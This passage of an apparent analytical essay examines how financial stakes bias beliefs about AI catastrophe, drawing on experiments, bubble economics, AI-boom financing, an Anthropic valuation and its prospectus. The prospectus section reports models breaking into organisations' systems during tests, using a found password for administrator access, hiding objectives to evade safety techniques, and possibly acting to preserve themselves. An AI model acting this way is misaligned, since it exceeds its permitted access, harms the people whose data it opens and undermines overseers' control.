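These effects are about a fifth of the average size in earlier laboratory studies. They are probably the better guide to professionals, since the debaters were skilled and cared about winning. They apply equally to people who campaign against AI development. A spokesperson for an AI company and one for a group that wants to stop it should each drift towards believing the position they argue for.

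A simple exercise can reduce this bias. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) used the same accident case with 98 business students and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case before estimating the award. The gap between the two sides' estimates was $4,676 with this exercise, compared with $21,783 without it, and 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35%. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference; they expected it in their opponents but thought themselves immune.

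### Wanting the danger not to be there

Farmers hoped for a profit and debaters hoped to win, but an investor thinking about AI catastrophe also has something to dread. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues, 2022; final version published 2024) studied dread in five experiments with about 1,700 people. Participants earned money for correctly identifying which of two patterns they saw on a screen. One of the patterns meant that a mild electric shock or, in other experiments, a loss of money might follow after a short wait. Their answers did not affect whether it did.

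People were worse at recognising a pattern when it signalled danger. This wishful thinking was stronger when the pictures were harder to read. Paying people more for accuracy reduced it only where extra effort could make the picture clearer. It disappeared when the patterns signalled a possible gain instead of a loss.

That last result is hard to reconcile with Mayraz's, whose participants could only gain. Together with Barron's null result, it suggests that fear distorts belief more reliably than the hope of profit does. But a columnist with no money in AI wants to live as much as a venture capitalist does, so fear gives both a motive to believe the danger is small. Fear could therefore explain why a whole society underweights the danger, and financial incentives would then explain only why investors underweight it more than other people do.

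### What mortgage managers did with their own money

The best field evidence comes from the American housing boom of the 2000s. After the crash, many people assumed that the bankers who packaged home loans into securities had known the loans were bad and sold them anyway. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this by looking at when bankers bought and sold their own homes. They compared 400 mid-level managers in securitised mortgages with 400 lawyers outside property law and 400 share analysts who did not follow housebuilders.

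A manager who secretly expected house prices to fall could have sold her home and rented, moved somewhere cheaper, or at least put off buying a second home. No client was watching, and none of these choices would have cost her a bonus. But from 2004 to 2006, the managers on average neither sold before the crash nor showed particular caution, and some groups aggressively increased their exposure to housing.

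This points to sincere misjudgement, because a home is often a family's largest investment, and someone who was only misleading others would have no reason to risk her own money on it. The stakes were also far larger than in any laboratory experiment. But there are other possible explanations. People buy houses to live in, and may stay near a school even when they expect the price to fall. A manager might have known that her own firm's loans were poor without expecting a national slump. These were also mid-level staff, so their bosses may have known more.

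The managers' sincerity doesn't show that their pay caused the mistake. Lawyers and share analysts also missed the crash, though they earned nothing from mortgage securities. The managers who bought most aggressively might have been optimists before they joined the industry. Given the study's results, knowing deceit is a poor general explanation of the mortgage boom, but the study doesn't show how much of the optimism was motivated belief and how much was ordinary error.

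A similar study of AI would compare what fund managers say about catastrophe with what they do in their personal accounts. A manager who publicly dismisses the risk of a survivable AI disaster but privately buys protection against one would be concealing her view. The best available signs that a manager takes extinction seriously would be her private saving and borrowing.

### When denial spreads

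In the experiments, people deceived themselves individually, but Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, examines when denial will spread through a company or a market. In his model, people get some pleasure or pain now from what they expect to happen later, and they can play down bad news. Doing so makes them feel better, but leads them to put effort or money into something that won't pay.

Other people's choices then matter because they change how bad the truth is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker gets bad news about a project. Denying it gives her hope, which adds 3 points of happiness, but leads her into mistakes that take away 5, for a total of −2. If she faces it, she avoids those mistakes but feels in advance half the effect her colleagues' choices will have on her. The effect itself reaches her later whether or not she faces the news, so the table leaves it out.

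| What her colleagues do | She faces the news | She denies it |
|---|---|---|
| They face the news and stop | 0 | −2 |
| They deny it, and will cost her 10 | −5 | −2 |
| They deny it, but will benefit her by 4 | +2 | −2 |

She does better to be realistic if her colleagues are, but if they are in denial and their mistakes will hurt her, the truth becomes too painful and she joins them. The same people with the same bad news could therefore all end up realistic or all in denial. In the bottom row, their misplaced effort still does her some good, so realism benefits her even more than before and denial doesn't spread. Bénabou also finds that denial in a hierarchy tends to pass from leaders to staff, because a leader's mistakes harm her subordinates more than their mistakes harm her.

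Applied to AI, the model suggests that denial should spread more easily about extinction than about a stock market crash. A trader who sees a crash coming can sell her shares at a high price to people who don't, so their denial makes her realism profitable. Nobody can sell her way out of extinction. If her colleagues' confidence speeds up a dangerous project, the truth only gets worse for her, and an employee who can't stop the project has the strongest motive to look away. (Some employees with valuable shares have warned anyway, so the pressure is not irresistible.)

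This remains a theory, and it has the same weakness as optimal expectations. In Bénabou's model, people deny less when denial harms them more. Mayraz's participants were no less biased when errors cost them more money, though a £5 bonus is too small to settle the question.

### How far the results stretch to extinction

The sums in the laboratory are tiny compared with a founder's shareholding. In theory, a larger stake could make beliefs more or less biased, since it strengthens the wish for good news but also makes a mistake more expensive. When Mayraz halved what participants gained from the price, the gap fell from £495 to £260, but those sessions had too few participants to rule out chance. The tasks were also short, whereas an investor has years to correct a mistake or to surround herself with people who share it.

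Accuracy bonuses are the main tool for separating what people believe from what they say, but they can't work for forecasts of extinction because nobody would be left to collect. Researchers could still use them to study smaller AI disasters. They could give some participants shares in an AI fund and others shares in an unrelated one, then pay for accurate forecasts of serious AI accidents over the next year. No published experiment seems to have done this or otherwise tested whether a financial stake changes beliefs about AI catastrophe.

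None of these experiments tested very small probabilities either. The debaters' estimates averaged near 50%, where there is room to move 7 points in either direction. In Mayraz's theory, a wish multiplies the odds of an event by a fixed factor, so the result can be roughly converted to smaller probabilities. A gap between 46.5% and 53.5% corresponds to a factor of about 1.3. If an advocate on one side put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, an equally informed advocate on the other would then say about 7.7%. If the bias were five times as strong, a factor of about 4, she would say 2.7%. To get from 10% down to 0.1%, the bias would have to reduce the odds by a factor of about 111.

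## Records of investment booms: when caution is costly

The people in those experiments stood to lose a few pounds or euros, but a fund manager who stays out of a boom can lose her clients before prices fall. The best records of this pressure come from the technology bubble of the late 1990s. They concern investors who doubted that internet shares were worth their price, rather than investors who thought the internet was dangerous, but they show how much any kind of caution costs investors while prices are rising.

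### Why informed investors stay in a bubble

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) shows why investors who know that a share price is far too high may prefer to keep holding. The usual argument that bubbles cannot last is that such investors can bring the price down by selling or shorting the shares.

In their model, share prices rise quickly, at first for good reasons. The good reasons run out at a moment nobody can date, but enthusiastic buyers keep pushing prices up at the same pace. Informed investors notice this one after another, and none of them knows whether she noticed early or late. Prices collapse once enough of them have sold. If too few sell, prices collapse anyway when the gap between price and value reaches its limit.

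No single investor can cause the collapse, so each has to decide how long to wait. Waiting another month earns her the growth in the share price, *g*, instead of the interest on safe assets, *r*. The danger is a crash during that month, which has probability *h* and would wipe out a fraction *β* of the price. An investor who cares only about her average return should stay as long as

*h* × *β* < *g* − *r*

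Suppose shares rise by 2.5% a month, safe assets earn 0.5% a month, and a crash would halve the share price. An investor should hold her shares unless the chance of a crash in the coming month is above 4%. A 4% monthly chance adds up to about 39% over a year, so she could believe there is more than a one in three chance of a crash within a year and still be right to hold for now.

Abreu and Brunnermeier find that if investors notice a bubble at sufficiently different times, their selling never ends it. The bubble continues long after all of them know about it, although together they have enough money to stop it.

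The same inequality applies to an investor who fears an AI disaster that most people would survive. Suppose the disaster would cut the price of AI shares by 80%. In a calm market, where those shares earn 0.4 percentage points a month more than safe assets, she should sell if she puts the chance of disaster above 0.5% a month, or about 6% a year. In a boom, where they earn 2 points more, she should sell only if she puts it above 2.5% a month, or about 26% a year. If she put it at 10% a year in both markets, she would sell in the calm market and hold in the boom.

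An investor who holds AI shares also has a reason to keep quiet about their risks. Abreu and Brunnermeier show that news can move prices by far more than its content justifies, because it gives informed investors a moment to sell together. If a famous investor called AI shares dangerous, she might start the crash before she had sold her own. Once she has sold, or has bet on a fall, she may gain by sounding alarmed.

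### What hedge funds did in the technology bubble

Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, checked whether sophisticated investors behave this way. They collected the quarterly shareholdings of 53 American hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. They defined technology stocks as the fifth of Nasdaq companies whose shares were most expensive relative to sales.

| End of quarter | Technology stocks in hedge funds' portfolios | Technology stocks in the whole market |
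|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | 16% | 14% |
| September 1999 | 29% | 17% |
| March 2000 (the peak) | 31% | 21% |

The filings left out short positions, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also examined the funds' returns, which rose and fell with technology stocks. This meant that unreported bets against the sector were not cancelling out the reported holdings. Even the funds that specialised in short selling, which managed about 0.3% of hedge fund money, did not single out technology stocks until after July 1999.

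Brunnermeier and Nagel think the managers knew that technology stocks were overpriced, because they tended to sell each stock at about the right time. On average they owned 0.54% of a technology company's shares one quarter before the price peaked and 0.40% at the end of the peak quarter. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings would have beaten similar stocks by about 4.5% a quarter, and they had no such success in other sectors. But the managers may still have shared the general enthusiasm, since twelve quarters are too few to rule out luck, and someone can be good at guessing which share will fall next without believing that the whole sector is overpriced.

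Judging by their trades, the hedge funds appear to have seen the danger and stayed invested for the profit, while the mortgage managers Cheng, Raina and Xiong studied seem to have missed it. Either could be true of shareholders who keep their AI shares.

Julian Robertson's Tiger Management sold virtually all its technology stocks in 1999, but clients withdrew money before the sector fell. In October the firm lengthened the notice period for withdrawals from three months to six, but one of its main funds still lost about a quarter of its assets to withdrawals in the last three months of the year. Robertson announced in March 2000 that he was closing the fund, just as technology stocks began to fall.

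His rivals at Soros Fund Management raised their technology holdings from under 20% to about 60% in the third quarter of 1999, and clients sent them more money. But they held the stocks too long. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran Soros's main fund, had known that the stocks were overvalued, and later explained, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." He resigned in April 2000, although the firm survived. These two cases are limited evidence because Brunnermeier and Nagel had complete records of client withdrawals for only one fund at each firm.

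*Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) found a similar pattern among institutions in general. From 1997 to March 2000, they bought more of the newly issued technology shares than individuals did. When prices fell, institutions sold heavily, while individuals, especially customers of discount brokers, bought faster. So professionals could hold technology shares during the boom partly because less informed people were willing to buy from them at the end.

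Tiger's clients left because of its poor returns. These records contain no evidence that they would have left because Robertson called internet shares absurd if he had owned the shares anyway.

### Frenzies, promises and the hype cycle

Abreu and Brunnermeier point out that bubbles have often accompanied real improvements, such as railways, electricity and the internet. The economist Carlota Perez gives a general account of this pattern in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She argues that in the first decades of a technological revolution, investors chase quick gains and pay for far more infrastructure than anyone yet needs, which ends in a crash. Governments then write new rules, and businesses use the surplus railways or cables over the following decades.

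On Perez's account, a crash would be weak evidence about whether AI is powerful, since the internet survived the crash of 2000. Serious regulation would also tend to arrive after the frenzy. That order is tolerable when the damage is bankruptcies, but it would work badly if the worst dangers appeared during the boom. However, Perez bases the pattern on five revolutions since the 1770s, and a historian has some freedom in deciding when each phase began and ended.

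Sociologists who study expectations, such as Harro van Lente, describe how a promise can help make itself true. When someone claims that a technology will soon do something remarkable, investors fund laboratories, engineers move into the field, and rivals join for fear of missing out. The extra effort produces progress, which makes the original claim look wise. The standard example is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, because chipmakers used it to plan their work.

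This gives people in an industry a practical reason to dislike doubters. If funding depends on confidence, a sceptic threatens next year's budget as well as morale. But many technologies have failed despite ample funding.

The best-known picture of a technology boom is the "hype cycle", which the research company Gartner has drawn since 1995. Expectations rise quickly to a peak, sink into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb gently to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. The cycle has not held up well as a general law. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle. Many spread without a crash, and about six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out. The vertical axis has no unit, so an analyst can place AI almost anywhere on the curve and nobody can prove her wrong until years later.

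### How the AI boom is paid for

The largest American technology companies used to pay for capital projects mostly out of profits. Their capital spending was $380 billion in 2025 and was expected to roughly double in 2026. In 2026, most of the hyperscalers (the few companies that run the largest data centres) invested more than the cash their businesses generated, according to *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, an article about European Central Bank findings in the Swedish business newspaper Realtid.

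The large technology companies are borrowing the difference. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales will more than double this year to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Realtid reports a European Central Bank estimate that by the end of June the large technology companies had made more than $4 trillion of commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets, far more than the debts that do. Much of the debt will outlast the advanced chips it pays for.

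AI suppliers are paying for some of their own sales. Realtid's *ECB varnar* describes how chipmakers and cloud companies invest in AI developers, which promise to buy their chips and computing time. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker gets its cash back, reports $10 billion of sales and still owns a stake in the developer, though no outside customer has paid for anything yet. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its stake and a major buyer.

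Some of this is ordinary business, since manufacturers have long lent customers the money to buy their machines. But it makes real demand "hard to gauge", in the words of the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). It also leaves fewer large companies that could financially withstand a slowdown in AI development. If a customer paused development, a chipmaker that owned shares in it would lose money on those shares as well as losing orders.

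Public share sales have grown too. European Central Bank staff expect American companies to raise about $212 billion from initial public offerings in 2026, up from about $44 billion in 2025. Such waves have often coincided with market peaks, and the bank warns that they can pass poorly understood risks to less informed buyers. Discount-brokerage customers who bought technology stocks in 2000 were such buyers.

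### The fall in AI shares

AI shares began to fall after 6 October 2026. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reports that by 20 November Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had lost 47.5% of its value, the Nasdaq index 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6%. Anthropic's shares reached $115.10 on their first day of trading and closed at $88.91 on their second, not far above the $83 investors had paid in the public sale.

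The fall had erased the Nasdaq's gains for the year, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). So by 20 November, a manager who had moved her clients out of the index in January had given up nothing. Six weeks earlier, she had been about 20% behind the index and might well have been losing clients.

Bomey lists five reasons: doubts about whether AI spending can last, tighter credit, possible limits on chip exports, a scandal around Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, and local votes to halt data centre construction. Fear that AI will do catastrophic harm is not among them, though some people who voted against data centres may have had it in mind. Nvidia's shares fell even though the company had just raised its sales forecast, which fits Abreu and Brunnermeier's point that news can trigger selling out of proportion to what it reveals about profits.

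Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November and its shares had their best day in 23 years, but they fell 5.86% the next day and dropped again in early trading on the 25th, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*. Fakti.bg's *Wall Street Journal* summarises the columnist James Mackintosh's view that a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers has burst, but that it is too early to tell whether a larger AI bubble is deflating.

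Central banks still think prices are high. Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that the Bank said on 26 November that share valuations looked "stretched" even after the fall. The European Central Bank has compared the rapid move to debt with both the dotcom and the American mortgage booms, without calling AI a bubble. TechCentral.ie's *ECB fears AI bubble and draws comparison with dotcom crash* reports that it also cited the recent collapse of an American hedge fund as a warning about AI investments made with borrowed money.

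### Could revenue justify the spending?

Fakti.bg cites estimates that technology companies could invest up to $7 trillion in infrastructure by 2030, with forecast revenue from it of up to $3.6 trillion. But a fast-growing business has to build before it sells. If AI sales were $100 billion in the first year (an invented figure) and doubled every year, they would total $3.1 trillion over five years, with more than half of that arriving in the fifth. If they grew by 50% a year instead, the total would be only $1.3 trillion. First-year sales are the same in both cases. An observer would therefore see a large gap between spending and sales early in a sound investment as well as in a bubble.

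The best support for the optimists is that demand for chips has kept rising, as Nvidia's higher forecast suggests. Buildings and power lines will also keep earning money after 2030. But rising sales don't guarantee profits, and chips wear out or become obsolete within years. Nvidia's sales are also weaker evidence of demand to the extent that Nvidia helps its customers pay. Whether the optimists are right depends on how fast outside customers' spending grows over the coming years.

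### Disappointing investors and harming the world

"AI risk" can mean that AI disappoints and investors lose money, or that AI succeeds and does catastrophic harm. Investor losses of this kind require AI to earn less than expected, while catastrophe usually requires it to be very capable. Good evidence that AI is weaker than its makers claim should therefore make an investor more worried about her shares and less worried about catastrophe, at least for the next few years.

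But profits can be low even when the technology is strong. The European Central Bank warns that cheaper AI models could undercut today's leading AI companies. Their shareholders would then lose money because powerful AI had become easy to get.

| What happens to AI | Shareholders in today's leaders | Danger of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| It is much weaker than expected | Lose | Lower |
| It is powerful, but cheap rivals take the profits | Lose | Remains, and more people have the technology |
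| It is powerful and profitable | Gain, unless disaster strikes | Remains |

An observer can't tell from a falling share price whether AI is in the first row or the second, so the autumn's losses are poor evidence that the danger has shrunk.

An investor has good financial reasons to spend most of her time on the risk that AI will disappoint. Suppose she owns $100 of AI shares and sees a 40% chance of a disappointment that would cost her $60, and a 5% chance of a survivable catastrophe that would cost her $80. Her expected losses are $24 and $4. Even if she takes the catastrophe seriously, she has reason to give disappointment six times as much attention. This calculation leaves out harm to people who own no shares.

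Worry about a bubble can also replace worry about the technology. A fund manager who warns clients that AI shares are expensive has shown she is prudent, and they may not ask her to warn them about the technology too. A columnist who calls AI overhyped can dismiss the promised profits and the predicted disasters together, without checking whether the same evidence counts against both.

Central banks' warnings show both the imbalance and its limits. The main market danger that the European Central Bank describes is disappointing news about AI adoption. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, warned of overvalued returns, late profits and weaker public trust, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). But the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also says that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is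 to align and control AI agents. It treats this as a cyber and operational risk to the financial system, which central banks are meant to protect. Bailey has since called for countries to test new AI models together, before and after release. Concern about bubbles has not displaced concern about control at the Bank of England, but nobody seems to have measured whether it has done so among investors.

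### Why commitments make a pause expensive

Suppose a company expects a new AI system to bring in $15 billion in its first six months, using $13 billion of computing power. Its safety team asks for a six-month delay. If the company rents its computers by the month, it loses $15 billion of sales but saves $13 billion of rent, a net loss of $2 billion. If it has already committed to paying for the computers, the delay costs the full $15 billion. The danger is the same in both cases, but the committed company needs a much stronger reason to wait.

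A company that delays could reduce the loss by using some of its idle computers for other work or by continuing to sell its older systems. But a company that already spends more than it earns would have to borrow to get through the delay, and lenders may refuse. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that some private credit funds have become choosier about AI projects because they worry they won't be repaid.

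The commitments also give other people a stake in continued development. Bondholders, chipmakers and data-centre owners would all lose money in a long pause, and would probably lobby against a law that imposed one. Contracts could reduce this problem by suspending payments when a regulator orders a halt, but the supplier would then bear the loss and would want to charge more for that risk.

### What a crash would do to safety

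A crash would slow dangerous work by making money scarce. Companies would train fewer large systems, some would close, and the survivors might feel less pressure to race. If Perez is right, governments would also find it easier to pass strict rules once the public stopped admiring the industry.

A crash could also make the surviving companies reckless, especially if they have borrowed heavily. Consider a company worth $1 trillion that is deciding whether to release a risky system. Success would add $200 billion to its value, and disaster would destroy it. If the company has no debt, its owners gain on average as long as the chance of disaster is below about 17%. If a crash halves both the company's value and the possible gain, the limit is still about 17%, because the owners stand to lose half as much for half the reward.

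Debt changes the result. If the same business owes $400 billion, the owners' stake is $600 billion before the crash, and they would accept a chance of disaster of up to 25%. After the crash, the business is worth $500 billion but still owes $400 billion. The owners then have only $100 billion to lose and $100 billion to gain, so they would accept a chance of up to 50%. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem with lenders among the victims. Lenders can forbid some gambles by contract, but they would need to understand the AI system well enough to recognise one.

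Companies short of cash might also cut safety research before products that sell, and bankrupt firms would sell their chips cheaply to buyers who may be less careful. Many people heard the promises and the warnings about AI from the same companies, and after a crash they might dismiss both as sales talk, even if the systems were as capable as before.

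## What valuation models and prospectuses count as risk

Before Anthropic's shares went on sale in November 2026, investors could read about its risks in analysts' valuations, which express risks in dollars, and in its prospectus, where the law required Anthropic to describe the risks itself. A valuation by the research firm PitchBook leaves out catastrophe, and the prospectus describes it in terms that no analyst could put into a model.

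### A valuation of Anthropic, line by line

In *Anthropic*, Rolfes (2026) valued the company for PitchBook in June, soon after private investors priced it at $965 billion. He first scored the company out of 10 on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Weight | Score | What could lower the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue quality | 25% | 9.2 | Too much growth coming from Google and Amazon, which are also shareholders |
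| Capital efficiency | 20% | 6.5 | Spending investors' money without generating cash |
| Governance | 20% | 8.0 | Founder control, or a legal structure that delays the share sale |
| Durability of its lead | 20% | 9.0 | Customers moving to other coding tools |
| Independence in computing | 15% | 8.0 | Relying on computers rented from SpaceX, a competitor |

The weighted average is 8.2, compared with 4.8 for OpenAI. Anthropic's mission to benefit humanity appears under governance as a risk to shareholders, because the company must legally balance the mission against their returns.

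Rolfes then used a discounted cash flow model, which adds up a company's expected future cash and marks down each year's amount by the discount rate. He estimated Anthropic's free cash flow in 2030, meaning the cash left after operating costs, taxes and investment. He assumed that shareholders require a return of 12% a year (the cost of equity, which serves as the discount rate) and that cash flow grows by 3% a year for ever after 2030. He doesn't print his formula, but the standard one reproduces his results to within about 1%:

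Value = 2030 free cash flow × 1.03 / (0.12 − 0.03) / 1.12⁴

Each dollar of free cash flow in 2030 therefore adds about $7.27 to the company's value today. The three cases differ mainly in gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs. Anthropic's direct costs are mostly for computing.

| Case | Gross margin | 2030 revenue | 2030 free cash flow | Value today | Compared with $965 billion |
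|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | Under 35% | $150–200 billion | $25–40 billion | $180–290 billion | −70% to −81% |
| Base | 40–50% | $250–350 billion | $75–120 billion | $550–875 billion | −9% to −43% |
| Bull | 55% or more | $400–500 billion | $160–225 billion | $1,150–1,650 billion | +21% to +70% |

Rolfes warns of "tail risks the market has not priced". They are a market correction, a geopolitical shock or a poor reception for SpaceX's share sale, any of which could stop Anthropic from listing. None of his cases includes extinction or a smaller AI disaster that leads governments to shut the company down.

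Another analyst mentioned dangerous AI, but mainly as a problem for the business. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road said the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for Anthropic's ability to grow. On that view, an AI system that breaks into other companies' computers matters to a valuation because customers might leave or regulators might delay the next product. An analyst could account for those risks by lowering the revenue forecast, without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

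### Adding the missing line

To include catastrophe in Rolfes's model, multiply each year's cash by the chance that the company still exists to earn it. If the hazard rate *h* is the yearly chance of losing everything, the chance of surviving four years is (1 − *h*)⁴, and the formula becomes:

Value = 2030 free cash flow × [(1 − *h*) / 1.12]⁴ × 1.03(1 − *h*) / [1.12 − 1.03(1 − *h*)]

The results below are an addition to Rolfes's model and don't appear in his note.

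| Yearly chance of losing everything | Fall in value | What $965 billion becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35% (about 10% over thirty years) | 5.5% | $912 billion |
| 1% | 14.7% | $823 billion |
| 2% | 26.4% | $710 billion |
| 5% | 50.8% | $475 billion |

A 1% chance of catastrophe each year lowers the company's value to shareholders by much more than 1%, because the risk accumulates over time and much of the value is far in the future. In Rolfes's model, about 43% of the value comes from cash that would arrive after 2040.

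Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years above 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). The low end of that estimate, 10% over ten years, is about 1% a year. If the risk continued at that rate, an investor who accepted it would value Anthropic about 15% lower than one who saw no risk.

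The effect of extinction risk on a company's value depends on when the risk occurs as well as on its total probability. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That risk would cut the company's value by 10% to 25% if it all came before 2030 and then passed, but would hardly affect the value if it came after 2060.

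### Why an analyst might leave it out

An analyst can omit this line in good faith because other uncertainties are larger and easier to reduce. A 1% hazard lowers the value by 15%, while Rolfes's bear case on margins lowers it by 70% to 81%. Anthropic spent 71 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the first quarter of 2026 and expected to spend 56 cents in the second, a drop large enough to move its gross margin from the bear case to the base case. Rolfes could expect audited figures on this within months, but he could not learn from a company's accounts whether the hazard was 0.01% or 2%.

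His clients also want to know which shares to buy, and extinction would make every share worthless. Suppose an electricity company's cash also grows by 3% a year, but its shareholders accept a return of 8% because the business is steadier. A 1% yearly chance of extinction cuts its value by 17.9%, slightly more than Anthropic's 14.7%, because a lower discount rate gives more weight to cash earned in the distant future. An investor who learned of the danger would have no reason to sell Anthropic and buy the electricity company, and if anything should do the opposite.

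The analyst could also reply that the discount rate already covers the danger. Adding a 1% hazard has the same effect as raising the rate from 12% to about 13.1%, and Rolfes doesn't explain his choice of 12%. If fear of extinction had already pushed up interest rates, and the cost of equity with them, adding a separate hazard would count that risk twice.

These are reasonable reasons to leave out extinction, but they are weaker for a disaster most people would survive. A serious accident followed by a ban on advanced AI could ruin Anthropic and leave the electricity company unharmed, so it would change which of the two was the better buy. A figure of 15% is also large enough to mention, since Rolfes himself describes a case in which Anthropic sells its shares at 15% to 20% below the private price.

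PitchBook sells research and does not underwrite share sales, so fees from this sale can't explain why it left out catastrophic risk. A simpler explanation is that analysts' models don't usually include that risk and few clients ask for it.

### When the best outcomes are also the most dangerous

The table of hazards assumes that catastrophe is equally likely whether Anthropic does well or badly. Catastrophe could be more likely if Anthropic does well, because AI that can do most human work would earn enormous profits and might also be the hardest kind to control. It could also be less likely if, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, businesses avoid AI that they can't control.

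If Rolfes's bear, base and bull cases are equally likely and each is valued at the midpoint of its range, Anthropic is worth about $783 billion on average before any allowance for catastrophe. The table shows the effect of varying the hazard from case to case while keeping its average at 1% a year.

| Where the danger lies | Fall in Anthropic's value | Fall in the electricity company's value |
|---|---|---|
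| 1% a year in every case | 14.7% | 17.9% |
| 3% a year in the bull case only | 21.5% | 13.3% |
| 3% a year in the bear case only | 3.6% | 13.3% |

If the risk of catastrophe is concentrated in the bull case, Anthropic loses much more than the electricity company, because catastrophe removes the futures in which Anthropic would have earned the most. An investor who fears extinction then has a reason to prefer the electricity company. If the risk were 5% a year, the bull case would be worth about $690 billion, slightly less than the middle of the base case, even though its profits would be roughly twice as large.

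So an analyst who wanted to include catastrophe would need to know both how large the danger is and how it varies with the company's success. The first row gives her a reason to ignore extinction when choosing between shares only if she has grounds to assume that the danger is the same in every case. An investor who buys Anthropic because she expects the bull case should examine most closely how dangerous that case would be.

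### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Risk factors, which are statements in a securities filing of what could harm the investment, took up 93 of its 335 pages, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026).

The sentence that attracted the most attention is carefully indirect. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "concerns have been raised", inside Anthropic and elsewhere, that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if it lacks appropriate safeguards. The company does not give an opinion on whether those concerns are right.

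It warns more directly about losing control: AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", because their aims differ from people's or they try to preserve themselves. It calls the company's safeguards "incomplete", and people have already got around them. Nolan reports a further warning that Anthropic's models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure their safety.

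Some of these warnings describe events that have already happened. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

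The company also warns about AI that helps build its successors. Claude writes a growing share of Anthropic's code and does some of its safety research, so a flaw in one model could damage the work meant to make the next one safe. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a warning that such flaws could be "difficult to detect or remediate". New models might also arrive too quickly for staff to test them adequately. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads self-improvement as the core of the company's business plan, since Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without self-improvement.

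Anthropic admits that a catastrophic incident could be too large for any single insurer to cover, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry. Shareholders therefore face the risk that a disaster could use up the company's own assets.

Nearly all of these passages end by describing harm to the company. KSAT quotes a warning that an accident at any AI developer could lead to a public backlash and strict regulation that "could adversely affect our business". The State of AI, a website, had predicted before publication that the lawyers would make this "translation", because securities law treats the worst outcome as financial.

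### What a risk factor does in law

American securities rules require a company that sells shares to the public to describe the material factors that make the investment risky. Courts treat a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. When an event may never happen, courts consider both its probability and the size of its effect on the company.

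If the company misstates or leaves out a material fact, people who bought the shares can sue it under the Securities Act of 1933, even if the mistake was honest. Their damages can't exceed the offer price, so a buyer who paid $83 for an Anthropic share could recover at most $83. Someone who owned no shares would have no claim under these provisions, however badly an AI accident had hurt her. The law on prospectuses therefore covers losses only up to about the amount investors paid for their shares, which is also the most they can lose under limited liability.

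A specific warning helps protect the company, because buyers find it harder to claim that an optimistic forecast misled them if the same document explained how the forecast might fail. The protection is much weaker if the company describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. This probably helps explain why Anthropic reported the four break-ins, and why it wrote that people have been able to circumvent its safeguards and may be able to again.

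The company's lawyers therefore have much more reason to include a serious danger than to leave it out. They would probably include a warning whether or not the danger was real, so the warning is weak evidence, like reassurance from an analyst whose firm earns fees from AI share sales.

Investors can model ordinary financial risks more easily because those come with numbers. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) lists some of Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing even if it goes unused, including $114.5 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. The company's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue. An analyst can estimate what would happen if two of them left, but the warning about humanity includes no yearly probability that she could use in the hazard calculation.

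Amodei and his staff had also talked about extinction in public for years, and a risk that investors already know about shouldn't move the share price when it appears again in a prospectus. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told KSAT that the disclosure rules let people understand the risks before they decide whether to invest. That is fair for an investor who had never heard the warnings, but the disclosure would not help her decide how much less to pay for the shares.

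### Extreme by one standard, mild by another

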